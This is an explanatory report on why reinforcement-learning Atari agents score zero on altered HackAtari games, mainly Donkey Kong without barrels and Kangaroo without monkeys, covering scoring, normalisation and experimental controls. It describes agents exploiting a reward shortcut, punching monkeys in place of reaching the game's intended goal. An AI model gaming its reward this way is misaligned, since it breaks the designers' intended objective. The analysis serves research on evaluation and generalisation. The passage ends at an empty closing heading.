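# Why trained Atari agents score zero on some altered games, and how such zeros should be reported

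## How Atari agents are trained, tested on altered games and scored

A program that has learned to play an Atari game can score thousands of points, then score zero when researchers remove a hazard, such as the barrels in Donkey Kong or the monkeys and coconuts in Kangaroo. People score more on these altered games than they do on the originals.

These programs are agents trained by reinforcement learning. Over millions of frames of play, an agent shifts towards the actions that earn points and develops a policy, a learned rule for choosing an action from what is on the screen. If a policy's score drops from thousands of points to zero on an altered game, the score alone doesn't show why. The policy may have lost a skill, the events that used to earn points may have vanished from the game, or the agent may be stuck in a corner. Zero may also be the lowest score the game can show, in which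 case mild and severe failures look the same.

### Learning from the score

Nearly all of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Marc Bellemare and colleagues presented it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a test of general ability. It offers hundreds of different games built to challenge human players, so a researcher can try one learning method on many of them. Commercial developers wrote the games long before researchers began training agents on them, so it is hard to accuse a researcher of designing the test to suit the method.

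The environment runs the original game program in an emulator. It sends the agent a picture, receives a joystick action, and then sends a reward equal to the resulting change in the game's score. In Freeway, where the player walks a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, the reward is 1 when the chicken reaches the far side and 0 otherwise. Each game has its own scoring rules, usually listed in its printed manual, according to documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software. A source of points is a kind of event that the game rewards. Freeway has one, but most games have several, and an agent can earn all its points from whichever it finds first.

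Two common training settings shape what the agent learns. Most of these experiments share code for PPO, one of the learning methods described below. This code clips every reward to −1, 0 or +1, so a small prize and a huge one count the same. It also discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward a hundred decisions away counts for a little over a third of one available now. As a result, frequent, nearby points weigh heavily in training, while a large bonus at the end of a long climb weighs less than its point value suggests.

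For an agent that plays from pixels, standard preprocessing turns each frame grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks four frames into a single input of 28,224 numbers. Frames are stacked because a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. When researchers recolour part of a game, the agent's input changes only in its shades of grey. The agent chooses an action once every four frames, and the game repeats that action in between.

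Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise one good sequence of button presses and ignore the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) surveyed how inconsistently researchers were testing their agents and proposed a remedy called sticky actions. With a fixed probability, usually 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This quickly disrupts a memorised sequence, but it is much less effective against a policy that relies on the wrong part of the screen.

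### The agents

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison of agents on altered games. It covers nearly every type of agent relevant to this report.

DQN (deep Q-network), the oldest of these agents, estimates how many points will follow from each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. C51 instead estimates, for each action, the probability of each of 51 possible totals. MDQN (Munchausen DQN) steadies training by adding a term to the reward that depends on how strongly the agent already favoured the action. i-DQN learns a chain of estimates, each serving as the target for the next, so it can perform several rounds of updating at once.

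PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, raising or lowering the probability of each action while keeping each change small. IMPALA is similar but gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel and uses a more complex network.

Object-based agents differ mainly in their input. Other software first finds the objects on the screen, and the agent receives either a picture with the background blanked out or a list of the objects and their positions. All the object-based agents in this comparison learn by PPO. One family, SCoBots, expresses its policy as decision trees that a person can read.

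### Editing a running game

The code of the Atari games is proprietary, so researchers cannot edit it to remove the barrels from Donkey Kong, for example. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the game's memory while it runs. The console's 128 bytes of working memory hold much of what changes during play, including objects' positions, speeds and sometimes colours. The Farama Foundation also lets agents read this memory directly instead of the picture.

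In Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into each makes the cars drive in line. To make a lasting change, such as removing an enemy, the toolkit has to write the value again at every step, because the game's own program is still running. Other edits, such as swapping in a different maze, need only one write when the game resets.

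The right cell to overwrite can be hard to find. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game restores its own value in cell 50 at the next step. Delfosse and colleagues used cell 21 to build a variant in which the opponent, after returning the ball, stands still until the agent has hit it back.

A variant here is a version of a game with one or more features deliberately changed. The first release had 50 variants of 16 games, and by 2025 the collection had more than 224 variants of over 33 games.

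A memory edit changes a value but leaves the rest of the program alone, which can have odd results. HackAtari's *Modified Atari Games* lists a River Raid variant with a straightened river, and warns that objects still appear at their old positions, where the player may be unable to reach them. The scoring rules also stay the same, so if a game awards points for dealing with an enemy, removing that enemy removes those points without replacing them.

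Some features of a game cannot be changed by editing the console's working memory. The standard example is the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions are not stored there. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, used a slower method and rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in editable code. Moving a ladder, replacing a character's image or turning a bonus into a penalty then takes a few lines. However, JAXtari is only a close imitation of the original games. Small differences in timing or collisions may remain, and Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues do not expect a policy trained on one system to work on the other. Agents have to be trained afresh on the rewrite, and in the published tests they were trained without sticky actions, so scores from the two systems are best kept separate.

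### Two studies of agents and people

Researchers had tested Atari agents on changed games before, mostly by making the games harder. A lower score on a harder game proves little, because people would score lower too. Both studies behind the main cases therefore rely largely on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. If people do as well or better on the changed game while a trained agent does worse, difficulty is unlikely to explain the agent's drop. Blüml and colleagues favour shortcut learning as the explanation, meaning that the agent relies on a cue or habit that earns points in the training game but isn't what the designers meant players to master. In Pong, their example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that an agent can watch the paddle instead.

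Both studies use zero-shot tests: the agent trains only on the original game and then plays the variant with no further training.

In the 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents from three random starting points for 10 million frames, or just under two days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. They use "frames" and "steps" interchangeably, so if the figure counts decisions, each lasting four frames, the real amount is 40 million frames. They then compared scores on nine variants of eight games. Each result is an average over 30 episodes, where an episode is one play-through from start to game over. They ended an episode early if it reached 100,000 frames, a little under half an hour of play, or 50,000 points, because an agent that can't be killed might otherwise go on scoring indefinitely.

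They trained a second set of PPO agents directly on each variant. This control shows whether the same method can learn to score on that variant at all, which a zero-shot test cannot show.

The human sample was small, with at least three players per average. Players practised a randomly chosen game until they felt comfortable, played the original for five minutes as a test, and then played a variant they had never seen. The 50,000-point cap also applied to them. With so few players, the exact human averages are not very reliable, but a large rise in the average is still hard to explain by chance differences between players.

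The 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues is much bigger, with agents tested on 32 variants of 17 games. They downloaded most of the agents from public collections and trained the pixel-based PPO agents themselves, generally for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. Two of the object-based types had only 40 million frames of training. The C51 results are incomplete because no public agent existed for some of the games. The comparison between PPO and IMPALA is less clear because PPO is listed with the small standard network from DQN in the main text but with an IMPALA-style network in the appendix.

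Each agent played ten episodes under each of three random seeds, again giving 30 episodes per version of a game. Sticky actions had a probability of 0.25, and each episode began with up to 30 idle moves to vary the opening position. The settings also include a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random action. This randomness gave a stuck agent a little help in getting loose.

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited players through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and assigned each person one of 15 games and one variant of it. Players practised on the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then were tested for 15 minutes on the original and then 15 on the variant. They earned £7, plus up to £3 for good scores in the two tests. In all, 160 people finished. After excluding those who had stopped playing seriously, skipped a phase or had technical trouble, Blüml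 and colleagues report 128 participants, but in discussing the results they give the number as 134, with at least eight per game. The difference is too small to change any conclusion.

More importantly, people received information that agents did not. Players read a page explaining the game's aim, controls and scoring. The sample page in the appendix, for Freeway, also told them that all the cars had been stopped. Agents get none of this and have to rely on what they learned in training. The fixed order of play is a smaller concern. Everyone played the original for about half an hour before the variant, so practice could explain part of any improvement. Tiredness would have the opposite effect, and Blüml and colleagues suspect it in Ms. Pac-Man, one of the few games where people did worse on the variant. The human scores are still useful for their main purpose, which is to check that a variant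 is no harder for someone who understands the game, but they are an unreliable measure of how much better people adapt than agents do.

### From points to percentages

Raw scores cannot be compared across games. Thirty points is an expert result in Freeway but a very low one in River Raid, where a player that presses buttons at random earns about 1,500. Researchers therefore measure scores against what this random player earns in the same game, called the random baseline.

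The random-play baseline has to come from the same version of the game as the agent's score, because random play can score very differently on an altered version. In Asterix, it earns about 219 points on the original and about 2,063 on a variant that replaces the hero with Obelix. An agent that scored 2,000 on both would be far above chance on the original and slightly below it on the variant.

The human-normalised score places an agent on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert:

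human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ |human score − random score|

Blüml and colleagues take the human score from professional game testers, as reported by Badia and colleagues (2020). Those testers never played the variants, so a normalised score on a variant still compares the agent with a human expert playing the original game.

The 2024 study summarizes episode scores with the ordinary mean. The two later papers use the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the middle half. Atari scores are skewed, so a couple of unusually good episodes can raise the mean far above what an agent usually achieves. The IQM is less sensitive to such episodes, but it hides rare successes. For example, if six of eight episodes score 0 and two score 200, the mean is 50 and the IQM is 0. For human players, Blüml and colleagues first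 take the IQM of each player's episodes and then average across players, so that someone who plays many short games does not count for more than someone who plays a few long ones.

Performance change, the measure that carries most of the argument about altered games, compares an agent with itself. Blüml and colleagues define it as follows, and Delfosse and colleagues use the same formula for JAXtari:

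performance change = [(variant score − random score on variant) − (original score − random score on original)] ÷ |original score − random score on original|

In an invented example, random play scores 100 points on the original game and 50 on the variant, while an agent scores 2,100 and 550. The agent's margin over random play shrinks from 2,000 to 500, so its performance change is (500 − 2,000) ÷ 2,000 = −0.75, or −75%. This is a partial loss, a drop that still leaves the agent well above random play.

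If the agent scores 0 on the variant, its margin there is −50 and its performance change is −102.5%. If random play also scored 0 on the variant, the change would be exactly −100%, whether the agent had scored 2,100 or 21,000 on the original. A zero-score collapse occurs when an agent that did well on the original scores zero in all or nearly all episodes of a variant. Gains have no matching limit. A person in the same invented game who went from 600 points to 2,550 would show a change of +400%.

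## Donkey Kong without barrels

Donkey Kong showed the widest gap between agents and people among the nine variants in the 2024 study. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the barrels, their trained agents' score fell from 3,480 points to zero, while all the people they tested reached the 50,000-point cap. Removing the barrels also removes most of the ways to score, so the game's scoring rules matter here.

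### How the game awards points

In the Atari 2600 version, released in 1982, the ape Donkey Kong holds Mario's kidnapped girlfriend at the top of the screen. The player steers Mario up a stack of ramps joined by ladders, some too broken to climb, while barrels roll down towards him. A barrel that hits Mario kills him, and the player has three lives per game. Reaching the top opens a second screen, where Mario has to remove rivets by running or jumping over them while fireballs follow him. After that, the game alternates between the two screens and gets harder.

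The printed scoring rules double as a list of the agent's rewards. Coleco's *Donkey Kong Atari 2600 Game Instructions Manual*, printed in 1982 and posted online in 2021, gives these values:

| What the player does | Points | Available on the first screen without barrels? |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps over a barrel | 100 | No |
| Smashes a barrel with the hammer | 800 | No |
| Reaches the top of the ramps | What is left of a 5,000-point bonus | Yes |
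| Removes a rivet | 100 | No, second screen only |
| Jumps over a fireball | 100 | No, second screen only |
| Smashes a fireball with the hammer | 800 | No, second screen only |
| Clears the rivet screen | What is left of a new 5,000-point bonus | No, second screen only |

The bonus is also a timer. It starts at 5,000 on each screen and counts down, and Mario dies if it reaches zero. A player who lingers on the ramps therefore loses points and eventually a life, even without barrels.

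Mario picks up the hammer by jumping at it. It lasts a few seconds, and he cannot climb ladders while holding it. *Donkey Kong (Atari 2600)*, a guide on the fan site The Mushroom Kingdom, lists one hammer on each screen. If the barrels are removed but the hammer stays, an agent that has learned to fetch it has nothing to smash and can't climb until the hammer disappears.

Without barrels, the only way to score on the ramps is to reach the top. A player who climbs five-sixths of the way up and stops scores zero, the same as one who never moves. Rivets and fireballs can earn points only after Mario has reached the top once.

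### The scores

Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents, random play and people:

| Player | Trained or practised on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agents | Original | Original | 3,480 ± 1,032 |
| PPO agents | Original | No barrels | 0 ± 0 |
| PPO agents | No barrels | No barrels | 0 ± 0 |
| Random play | None | No barrels | 0 ± 0 |
| People | Original | Original | 7,320 ± 3,961 |
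| People | Original | No barrels | 50,000 ± 0 |

The figure after each ± is a standard deviation, which for the agents measures the spread between episodes. Donkey Kong never takes points away, so an average of zero means that every episode ended on zero. With three lives in each of 30 episodes, the agents had up to 90 chances to reach the top, but they never did.

The human scores have no spread for a different reason. Removing the barrels took away what Delfosse and colleagues call the natural cause of death, and every player reached the 50,000-point cap. The average would have been the same whether the players were all equally good or one of them could have scored 500,000 without the cap.

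Human players could still die without barrels in the game. HackAtari's *Modifications* page lists unlimited time as a separate option from removing the barrels, and the 2024 study used only the barrel option, so the clock presumably kept running. A player who heads straight for the ladders is unlikely to run out of time. Fireballs may also have remained on the rivet screen, since the description of the variant mentions only barrels. People survived the remaining dangers for a long time. Clearing a screen earns a bonus of less than 5,000 points, so a player who earned little else would have to clear more than ten screens to reach the cap.

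The comparison is therefore limited at both ends, with the agents at the lowest score the game can show and the people at a ceiling that the researchers imposed. Expressing the scores as performance change doesn't fix this. The change is exactly −100% for the agents and at least +583% for people. The true figure for people could be any amount higher, but past some point it would mostly measure how long they were willing to keep playing.

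### Why the agents scored nothing

According to Delfosse and colleagues, removing the barrels makes the game simpler, so people can walk safely to the end of the level. They say the agents never learned to do that because they received no reward for it during training.

The scoring rules support part of this. Without barrels, an agent can score only by finishing the ramps, so a policy that only jumps over or smashes barrels scores zero.

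The claim about training is an inference, though a plausible one. Training clips rewards to 1, so jumping a barrel, smashing one and collecting thousands of bonus points all count the same, and discounting favours whichever comes soonest. If the climb takes 20 seconds, or 300 decisions, reaching the top is worth about 0.05 at the start of the climb, while a barrel that Mario is about to jump is worth nearly 1. Barrels keep coming, so an agent can collect rewards steadily near the bottom. It can't discover that reaching the top is also rewarded until it has got past all the barrels at least once, before it has any reason to try.

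But agents could average 3,480 points with or without finishing a level. About 35 barrel jumps would produce that score, as would four hammer hits and three jumps, or one trip to the top with 3,000 points of bonus left plus five jumps. In the last case, the agents could reach the top with barrels on the screen but failed once the barrels were gone, which would be a real loss of skill. Counting how often the agents scored from each source on the original game would settle the matter, but Delfosse and colleagues published only the totals.

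Nor did they record what the agents did on the variant. They give no measure of how high Mario climbed, how often he jumped or how each life ended. Several quite different failures would all produce a zero:

- Mario stays on the bottom ramp and jumps now and then until the clock runs out. The agent is doing what used to earn points, and the points have vanished.
- Mario climbs most of the way and then stops or turns back. The agent has learned a good deal about ladders, and the score registers none of it.
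- Mario pushes against the edge of the screen for the whole episode. The agent may depend on barrels as a cue for what to do next, so that an empty ramp leaves it stuck.

An agent could also score zero by never starting the game. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, Donkey Kong stays frozen until the player presses the fire button, and until then no reward arrives and the episode never ends by itself. A failure to start is unlikely to explain the agents' result, since they managed to start the original game and training code for Atari games often presses fire automatically. It can't explain the zero from random play, because half of the joystick's 18 possible actions include the fire button. Still, checking a log of Mario's position would rule it out in a few seconds.

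The highest ramp reached would be the most useful missing number. If the agents trained on the original game usually got halfway up and random play never left the bottom, the agents would have learned something about climbing that the score does not measure. If both stayed at the bottom, Delfosse and colleagues' account would look much stronger.

### Training without barrels doesn't help

PPO agents that trained on the variant from the start also scored zero (third row of the table). They had nothing to adapt to, which complicates the usual reading of the zeros as a failure to adapt.

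A new agent acts almost at random, and random play scores zero on this variant. If the agent never gets Mario to the top by chance, every episode returns zero, so it can't learn which actions are better. The usual settings also include a small bonus for varying its actions, which keeps the agent close to random play, so its score can easily stay at zero.

To illustrate the odds with invented numbers, suppose Mario has to climb five ladders and a random player has a 1 in 20 chance of getting up each one before the clock runs out. The chance of reaching the top is then 1 in 3.2 million per life. At 30 seconds per life, the training run contains about 5,600 lives if the reported 10 million steps are frames, or 22,000 if they are decisions. Most agents would finish training without scoring a point. In the original game, a random player can earn 100 points with one lucky jump.

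In Donkey Kong without barrels, only human players showed that higher scores were reachable. The level can be finished, but PPO doesn't learn to finish it with this amount of training. The zeros in Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts follow the same pattern.

PPO agents trained directly on Donkey Kong without barrels also score 0, which changes what the original agents' zero is evidence of. Researchers call a policy brittle if it does well in training and breaks under a small change. To show brittleness, it helps to know that the same learning method can handle the changed game when it trains there. Boxing passes this check. On a variant that disables one of the player's arms, agents trained on the original game score 1.9, while agents trained on the variant score 82.2. The gap of about 80 points roughly estimates what the original agents failed to carry over. In Donkey Kong the same subtraction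 gives 0 − 0 = 0, so by this measure the original agents lost nothing.

Still, the agents had millions of frames of practice with the same ramps and ladders, and they couldn't reach the top even with no barrels in the way. If Delfosse and colleagues are right about the training rewards, though, the agents had never learned to climb to the top, so removing the barrels could not have broken that skill. The variant exposed a gap in what the agents had learned. It is weak evidence about how well they adapt, because a policy that adapted perfectly to the missing barrels would still need to treat the top as a goal. People can work out that goal from the ladders and the kidnapped girlfriend before they have scored a point.

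### A later test with a rule-based helper

A few months later, *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on Donkey Kong without barrels again. PPO agents still scored zero, this time averaged over ten random seeds. The paper's proposed agent, also called BlendRL, earned an average return of 263 ± 124.

BlendRL combines a neural network that plays from pixels, much like PPO, with a short set of rules about objects: if Mario is on a ladder, go up; if a ladder is to his right or left, go that way. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules from the researchers' instructions, and training adjusted the weight of each rule. Another component gives more weight to the network when a barrel is close and to the rules when nothing is near Mario. With the barrels gone, the agent relies on the ladder rules, and Shindo and colleagues report that it can still complete the level.

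This fits the idea that PPO's problem is climbing. BlendRL was given the useful part of the solution in advance, so it didn't have to reach the top by chance. Its success is weak evidence about whether an agent could learn to climb from the score alone.

The results on the original game help explain why climbing is so hard to discover there. Shindo and colleagues also tested NUDGE, an agent that uses the same ladder rules but has no pixel-based network to deal with barrels. It averaged 122 points, little more than a single barrel jump is worth. Knowing where the ladders are is evidently not enough for Mario to reach the top while barrels are falling. DQN scored 253 points, so it can't have been finishing levels regularly either, since one quick climb would have earned several times as much. Running NUDGE on the version without barrels would be a good test of whether the ladder rules are sufficient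 by themselves, but Shindo and colleagues give no score for it.

They also list two other changes for Donkey Kong. Mario starts from a random position, and the first screen repeats after each success. In HackAtari, the random start is one of ten positions. If these settings applied to the test without barrels, the PPO agents failed even with varied starting points, which is somewhat worse than failing from the bottom every time. If they also applied during training, some starts may have made the top easier to reach, and the claim that PPO never had a chance to find the reward would be harder to defend. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the settings applied in either case.

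The return of 263 is also hard to interpret, because it probably isn't in game points. In the same work, BlendRL's return on Kangaroo is 186 in one comparison and its raw game score is 12,619 in another, so the returns appear to use a different scale. Comparing 263 with the 50,000 points that people earned would therefore be a mistake. If 263 were in game points, it would mean that BlendRL finished very few levels, since each success should be worth thousands. PPO's zero is easier to interpret, because it means no net reward on either scale.

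It is unclear how independent the second test is. The two papers share authors, and both give a human score of 7,320 on the original game. For PPO on the original, Shindo and colleagues report 2,080 ± 1,032, while the earlier paper reported 3,480 ± 1,032. Two separate sets of agents would be unlikely to have exactly the same standard deviation. One of the averages may be a copying error, or the later paper may have reused earlier results. The discrepancy affects how BlendRL compares with PPO, since BlendRL's 3,541 points on the original game are 70% above the later PPO figure but less than 2% above the earlier one. The discrepancy does not affect the zeros, but it is a reason not to count them as two fully separate findings.

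Longer training might change the result. Shindo and colleagues trained their agents on Donkey Kong for 15,000 episodes, until the returns levelled off, and they describe PPO as often getting trapped in poor policies. This suggests that more of the same training wouldn't help much, although returns can rise again if an agent happens to find a new source of reward. Blüml and colleagues trained their PPO agents up to 20 times as long as in the 2024 study, but the main text of their paper reports no result for Donkey Kong. The evidence against agents on this game therefore comes from two small tests by overlapping groups of researchers, both of which recorded the final score but not where Mario went.

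## Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts

Kangaroo shows the same pattern of zeros as Donkey Kong, but researchers have studied it in more detail. Two studies tested agents on a version without monkeys and coconuts, and the later one covered six types of pixel-based agent after much longer training. In the original game, agents generally stay on the first floor and punch monkeys. Two further experiments, which changed the player's starting position and the agent's rewards, help explain why agents don't learn to climb.

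### How the game awards points

The player controls a mother kangaroo, who has three lives and must climb ladders from floor to floor to rescue her joey at the top left of the screen. Monkeys punch her and throw coconuts at her, and more coconuts fall from the top floor. Completing the first level opens the next.

The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Delfosse and colleagues don't say how many points each is worth, so readers can compare punching with rescuing only indirectly, through agents' total scores.

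The No Danger variant turns off both the monkeys and the coconuts. The agent can no longer earn points by punching monkeys, but the fruit and the joey are still there. An agent that climbs partway can therefore score by reaching a piece of fruit, whereas on the first screen of Donkey Kong without barrels it can't score before reaching the top. The fruit can't be very easy to reach, though, since random play scored zero on the variant in both studies.

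### The first test

In the 2024 study, PPO agents averaged 1,838 ± 650 points on the original game and 0 ± 0 on the variant. PPO agents that trained on the variant from the start also scored 0 ± 0, as did random play. People scored 2,344 ± 1,434 points on the original and 12,200 ± 1,555 on the variant.

The human result is more informative here than in Donkey Kong, where every player hit the 50,000-point cap. The average Kangaroo score is less than a quarter of the cap, so it reflects how well people played. Their gain of nearly 10,000 points is more than six times the standard deviation of either score, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only a few players.

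As in Donkey Kong, agents trained on the variant itself also failed, so the original agents' zero is weak evidence of a failure to adapt. Delfosse and colleagues write in their main text that agents trained on the variants consistently master them, but this is not true of Kangaroo. They qualify the claim in an appendix, where they explain that agents failed to learn a version of Seaquest because rewards were too rare, and liken Kangaroo to it.

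### Twenty times more training

An agent with so little training might simply not have reached the top of the original game yet. Blüml and colleagues tested the same variant with agents that had trained for 200 million frames, 20 times the figure in the earlier study. Their scores are interquartile means (IQMs), with 95% confidence intervals in the last column:

| Player | Original | Variant | Interval on the variant |
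|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 | 19 | 0 to 50 |
| C51 | 7,456 | 6 | 0 to 37 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| i-DQN | 14,269 | 15 | 0 to 54 |
| MDQN | 13,588 | 81 | 50 to 100 |
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Study participants | 460 | 2,431 | 1,616 to 3,414 |
| Professional game testers | 3,035 | Not tested | – |

After more training than in the 2024 study, PPO scored more than seven times as high on the original game, but it still scored zero on the variant without monkeys and coconuts. The size of the improvement is approximate because the two studies average their episodes differently and may have used different networks.

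All six agents beat the professional testers on the original game. IMPALA scored twice as much as the testers, and i-DQN scored nearly five times as much. Ordinary participants scored 460 points, about a thirtieth of PPO's score. On the variant, the participants scored 30 times as much as MDQN, the best agent on that version.

In both studies, people scored about five times as much without the monkeys and coconuts. Scores were much higher overall in the 2024 study, perhaps because its few players could practise for as long as they liked. That such different groups improved by a similar factor makes it more likely that the variant is easier for people.

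The 2025 study didn't repeat the most useful control, which is to train agents on the variant itself. We therefore don't know whether PPO would eventually find the fruit or the joey there with 20 times more experience. The longer training on the original game rules out too short a run as the reason for the collapse, but PPO may still be unable to learn the variant.

Object-based agents did no better. One of them, which sees objects only as plain shapes on a blank background, scored 8,425 points on the original and 0 on the variant. Another, which sees the objects' own pixels with the background removed, also scored 0 on the variant, but it had scored only 112 on the original, so the drop was small. These agents don't have to pick the kangaroo out of a cluttered picture, so trouble recognising objects is unlikely to be the main reason for the zeros, and the agents may instead have no reason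 to climb.

### How many episodes scored nothing

The small nonzero scores in the table show that DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN each scored in at least a quarter of their episodes. With 30 episodes, the usual calculation of the IQM drops the seven highest and seven lowest scores and averages the other 16. If the result is above zero, the agent scored in at least one of those 16 episodes and in the seven with the highest scores, which makes at least eight of the 30.

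The agents appear to have earned their points in prizes of 100. Across the 16 episodes in the middle group, totals of 100, 300 and 1,300 points give averages of 6.25, 18.75 and 81.25, which round to the scores of C51, DQN and MDQN. If each scoring episode in that group earned 100 points, MDQN scored in about 20 of its 30 episodes. The prizes were most likely pieces of fruit, since reaching the joey requires the whole climb.

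MDQN therefore did slightly better than random play, which had an IQM of zero, but it still lost 99.4% of its score, so it hardly adapted. Among the pixel-based agents, only PPO and IMPALA meet the strict definition of zero-score collapse. Even for them, up to seven episodes could have scored and still left the IQM at zero, though very few probably did, since the interval was 0 to 0.

As with Donkey Kong, nobody reported how high the agents climbed. Kangaroo's score reflects partial progress slightly better because fruit earns points, but an agent that climbs a ladder and misses the fruit gets the same zero as one that stays in a corner.

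### Punching instead of climbing

An earlier paper on making agents easier to inspect helps explain these results. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced the SCoBots agents. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the paper found that agents in Kangaroo learn to punch monkeys instead of saving the joey, because the joey is harder to reach.

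The habit of punching monkeys could well explain the zeros. Monkeys come to the kangaroo, so an agent can earn points without climbing a ladder. With enough training, it can become extremely good at this without learning anything about the upper floors. When the monkeys are removed, the agent has nothing left to punch, and the remaining points are in places it may never have visited.

Delfosse and colleagues add that fighting monkeys leads to scores 4.5 times as high as pursuing the goal described in the game's manual. They support this with learning curves from two groups of agents, one that learned to punch monkeys in the original game and one that learned to reach the joey on an easier variant. The ratio therefore seems to compare the scores the two groups reached after short training, rather than the points awarded for a punch and for a rescue.

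In the same study, people earned 12,200 points on the variant, where punching is impossible, more than six times what the PPO agents earned on the original. A good player can evidently score well from fruit and rescues when nothing is attacking. People also scored somewhat more than those PPO agents on the original game. Only the agents trained for longer in the 2025 study far outscored people, presumably by punching monkeys more reliably.

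Reward clipping and discounting strengthen the habit of punching monkeys. With clipped rewards, punching one monkey counts as much as rescuing the joey. Suppose an agent can punch a monkey every four seconds, or 60 decisions, while the joey is 20 seconds away. After discounting, future punches are worth about 1.2 in total and the rescue about 0.05. These timings are invented, and fruit on the way up would add to the value of climbing, but the agent needs a strong reason to stop punching monkeys while they keep coming.

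Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues report that PPO agents in JAXtari, their rewrite of the Atari games, find the same shortcut in Kangaroo as agents in the original emulator. JAXtari uses new code and the agents trained without sticky actions, so the shortcut is unlikely to come from a quirk of the emulator or from sticky actions. The game's rules and rewards, which the researchers reproduced as closely as they could, are the more plausible cause.

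They also tested agents trained on their version of Kangaroo on altered versions of it, but published the scores only as plots, so it is hard to say exactly how large each loss was. Still, the list of changes shows how researchers could test parts of the explanation separately. It includes separate switches for monkeys, thrown coconuts, falling coconuts and fruit. Other options move the ladders, start the player on the second floor or replace the joey's image with a monkey's.

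Starting an agent near a joey that looks like a monkey would help test whether its policy depends on the monkey's appearance. If the agent went over to punch the joey, the policy probably does. Moving the ladders would be more useful for an agent that already climbs, because it would show whether the agent looks for ladders or has memorised a route.

The evidence for monkey-punching is incomplete, however, because neither of the two studies that tested the No Danger variant breaks down the agents' scores by source. The 13,525 points that PPO earned after long training may have come almost entirely from monkeys, or they may have included fruit and some rescues. As in Donkey Kong, a count of points by source would show whether the agents had learned a skill that they could lose.

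### Starting on a higher floor

A variant called Safe and Close gives the clearest evidence about why agents don't learn the climb. Like No Danger, it removes the monkeys and coconuts, but it also starts the kangaroo at random on the first, second or third floor. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained on this variant learn to reach the joey.

PPO agents trained on No Danger scored zero. Both variants remove the same enemies, so the starting floor is the obvious explanation for the difference. The joey is on the fourth floor, so an agent that starts on the third has only one ladder to climb and a reasonable chance of reaching the joey by nearly random movement. After doing so a few times, it learns that the third floor is valuable. When it starts on the second floor, it can then aim for the third, from which it already knows how to score. It can learn to score from the first floor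 in the same way.

When the agent starts only on the first floor, it has to complete much more of this sequence by luck before it is rewarded for rescuing the joey. Collecting fruit could give it an earlier reward, but the zeros suggest that it rarely or never collected any. The No Danger variant has no monkeys to distract the agent, so this result is strong evidence that rare rewards are enough to stop PPO from learning it.

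The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the climb the agents learned. If each starting floor is equally likely, a third of episodes begin just one ladder below the joey. An agent could get a respectable average score by succeeding in those episodes and failing in most of the others. Scores for each starting floor would show whether agents that begin at the bottom also reach the joey.

Safe and Close also tests what agents can learn by practicing on the variant, not what agents trained on the original game already know. To test that existing knowledge, researchers could take PPO agents trained on the original game and, without further training, start them on the third floor with no monkeys or coconuts. If the agents went straight to the joey, they would know what to do near the top and lack only the lower part of the climb. If they stood still or punched the air, they probably never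 learned that the joey was worth reaching. HackAtari already has an option for choosing the starting floor, so the test would need very little new code.

### Paying for progress

In the second experiment, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues kept the game's obstacles but changed the reward, so that the agent was rewarded for the mother kangaroo's progress towards her joey. Delfosse and colleagues later added this reward to HackAtari and say they reproduced the earlier results, but they give no Kangaroo scores for it.

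Rewarding progress solves the agent's problem differently from starting it on a higher floor. Every bit of progress earns a reward, so the agent can learn that climbing is useful without first reaching the joey by accident. It can improve the route one part at a time, from the beginning.

The changed behaviour is evidence that the monkeys and ladders don't by themselves prevent this type of agent from learning to approach the joey. But rewarding progress both makes rewards more frequent on the way up and increases the reward for climbing relative to punching. The experiment therefore can't show whether ordinary agents ignore the joey because they never find it or because punching earns more reward even after they have found it.

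Training agents on the original game with random starting floors would help separate these explanations. The monkeys and the usual rewards would remain, but some agents would start close enough to the joey to discover it. If they kept rescuing it, the main problem would be failing to find it. If they discovered it but went back to punching monkeys, the relative rewards for punching and rescuing would matter more.

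### Agents with built-in rules

Rules written by people or language models are another way around the problem, because they can make an agent climb before it has earned any points by climbing. BlendRL, the agent with ladder rules that made some progress in Donkey Kong, reached a raw score of 12,619 on Kangaroo. This is close to the 13,525 that PPO reached after long training, but the scores are little evidence of how either agent earned its points, since one could be rescuing joeys and the other punching monkeys.

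Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues also point to Kintsugi, a 2026 method that represents a policy as an editable set of rules and corrects bad behavior by changing those rules. In principle, a researcher could find the rule that keeps the kangaroo on the first floor and replace it with one that sends her to a ladder. Delfosse and colleagues mention both methods as promising uses for JAXtari but give no Kangaroo scores for either, so for now the argument for rule-based agents on this variant is based only on how they work.

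### Whether a monkey-punching agent is misaligned

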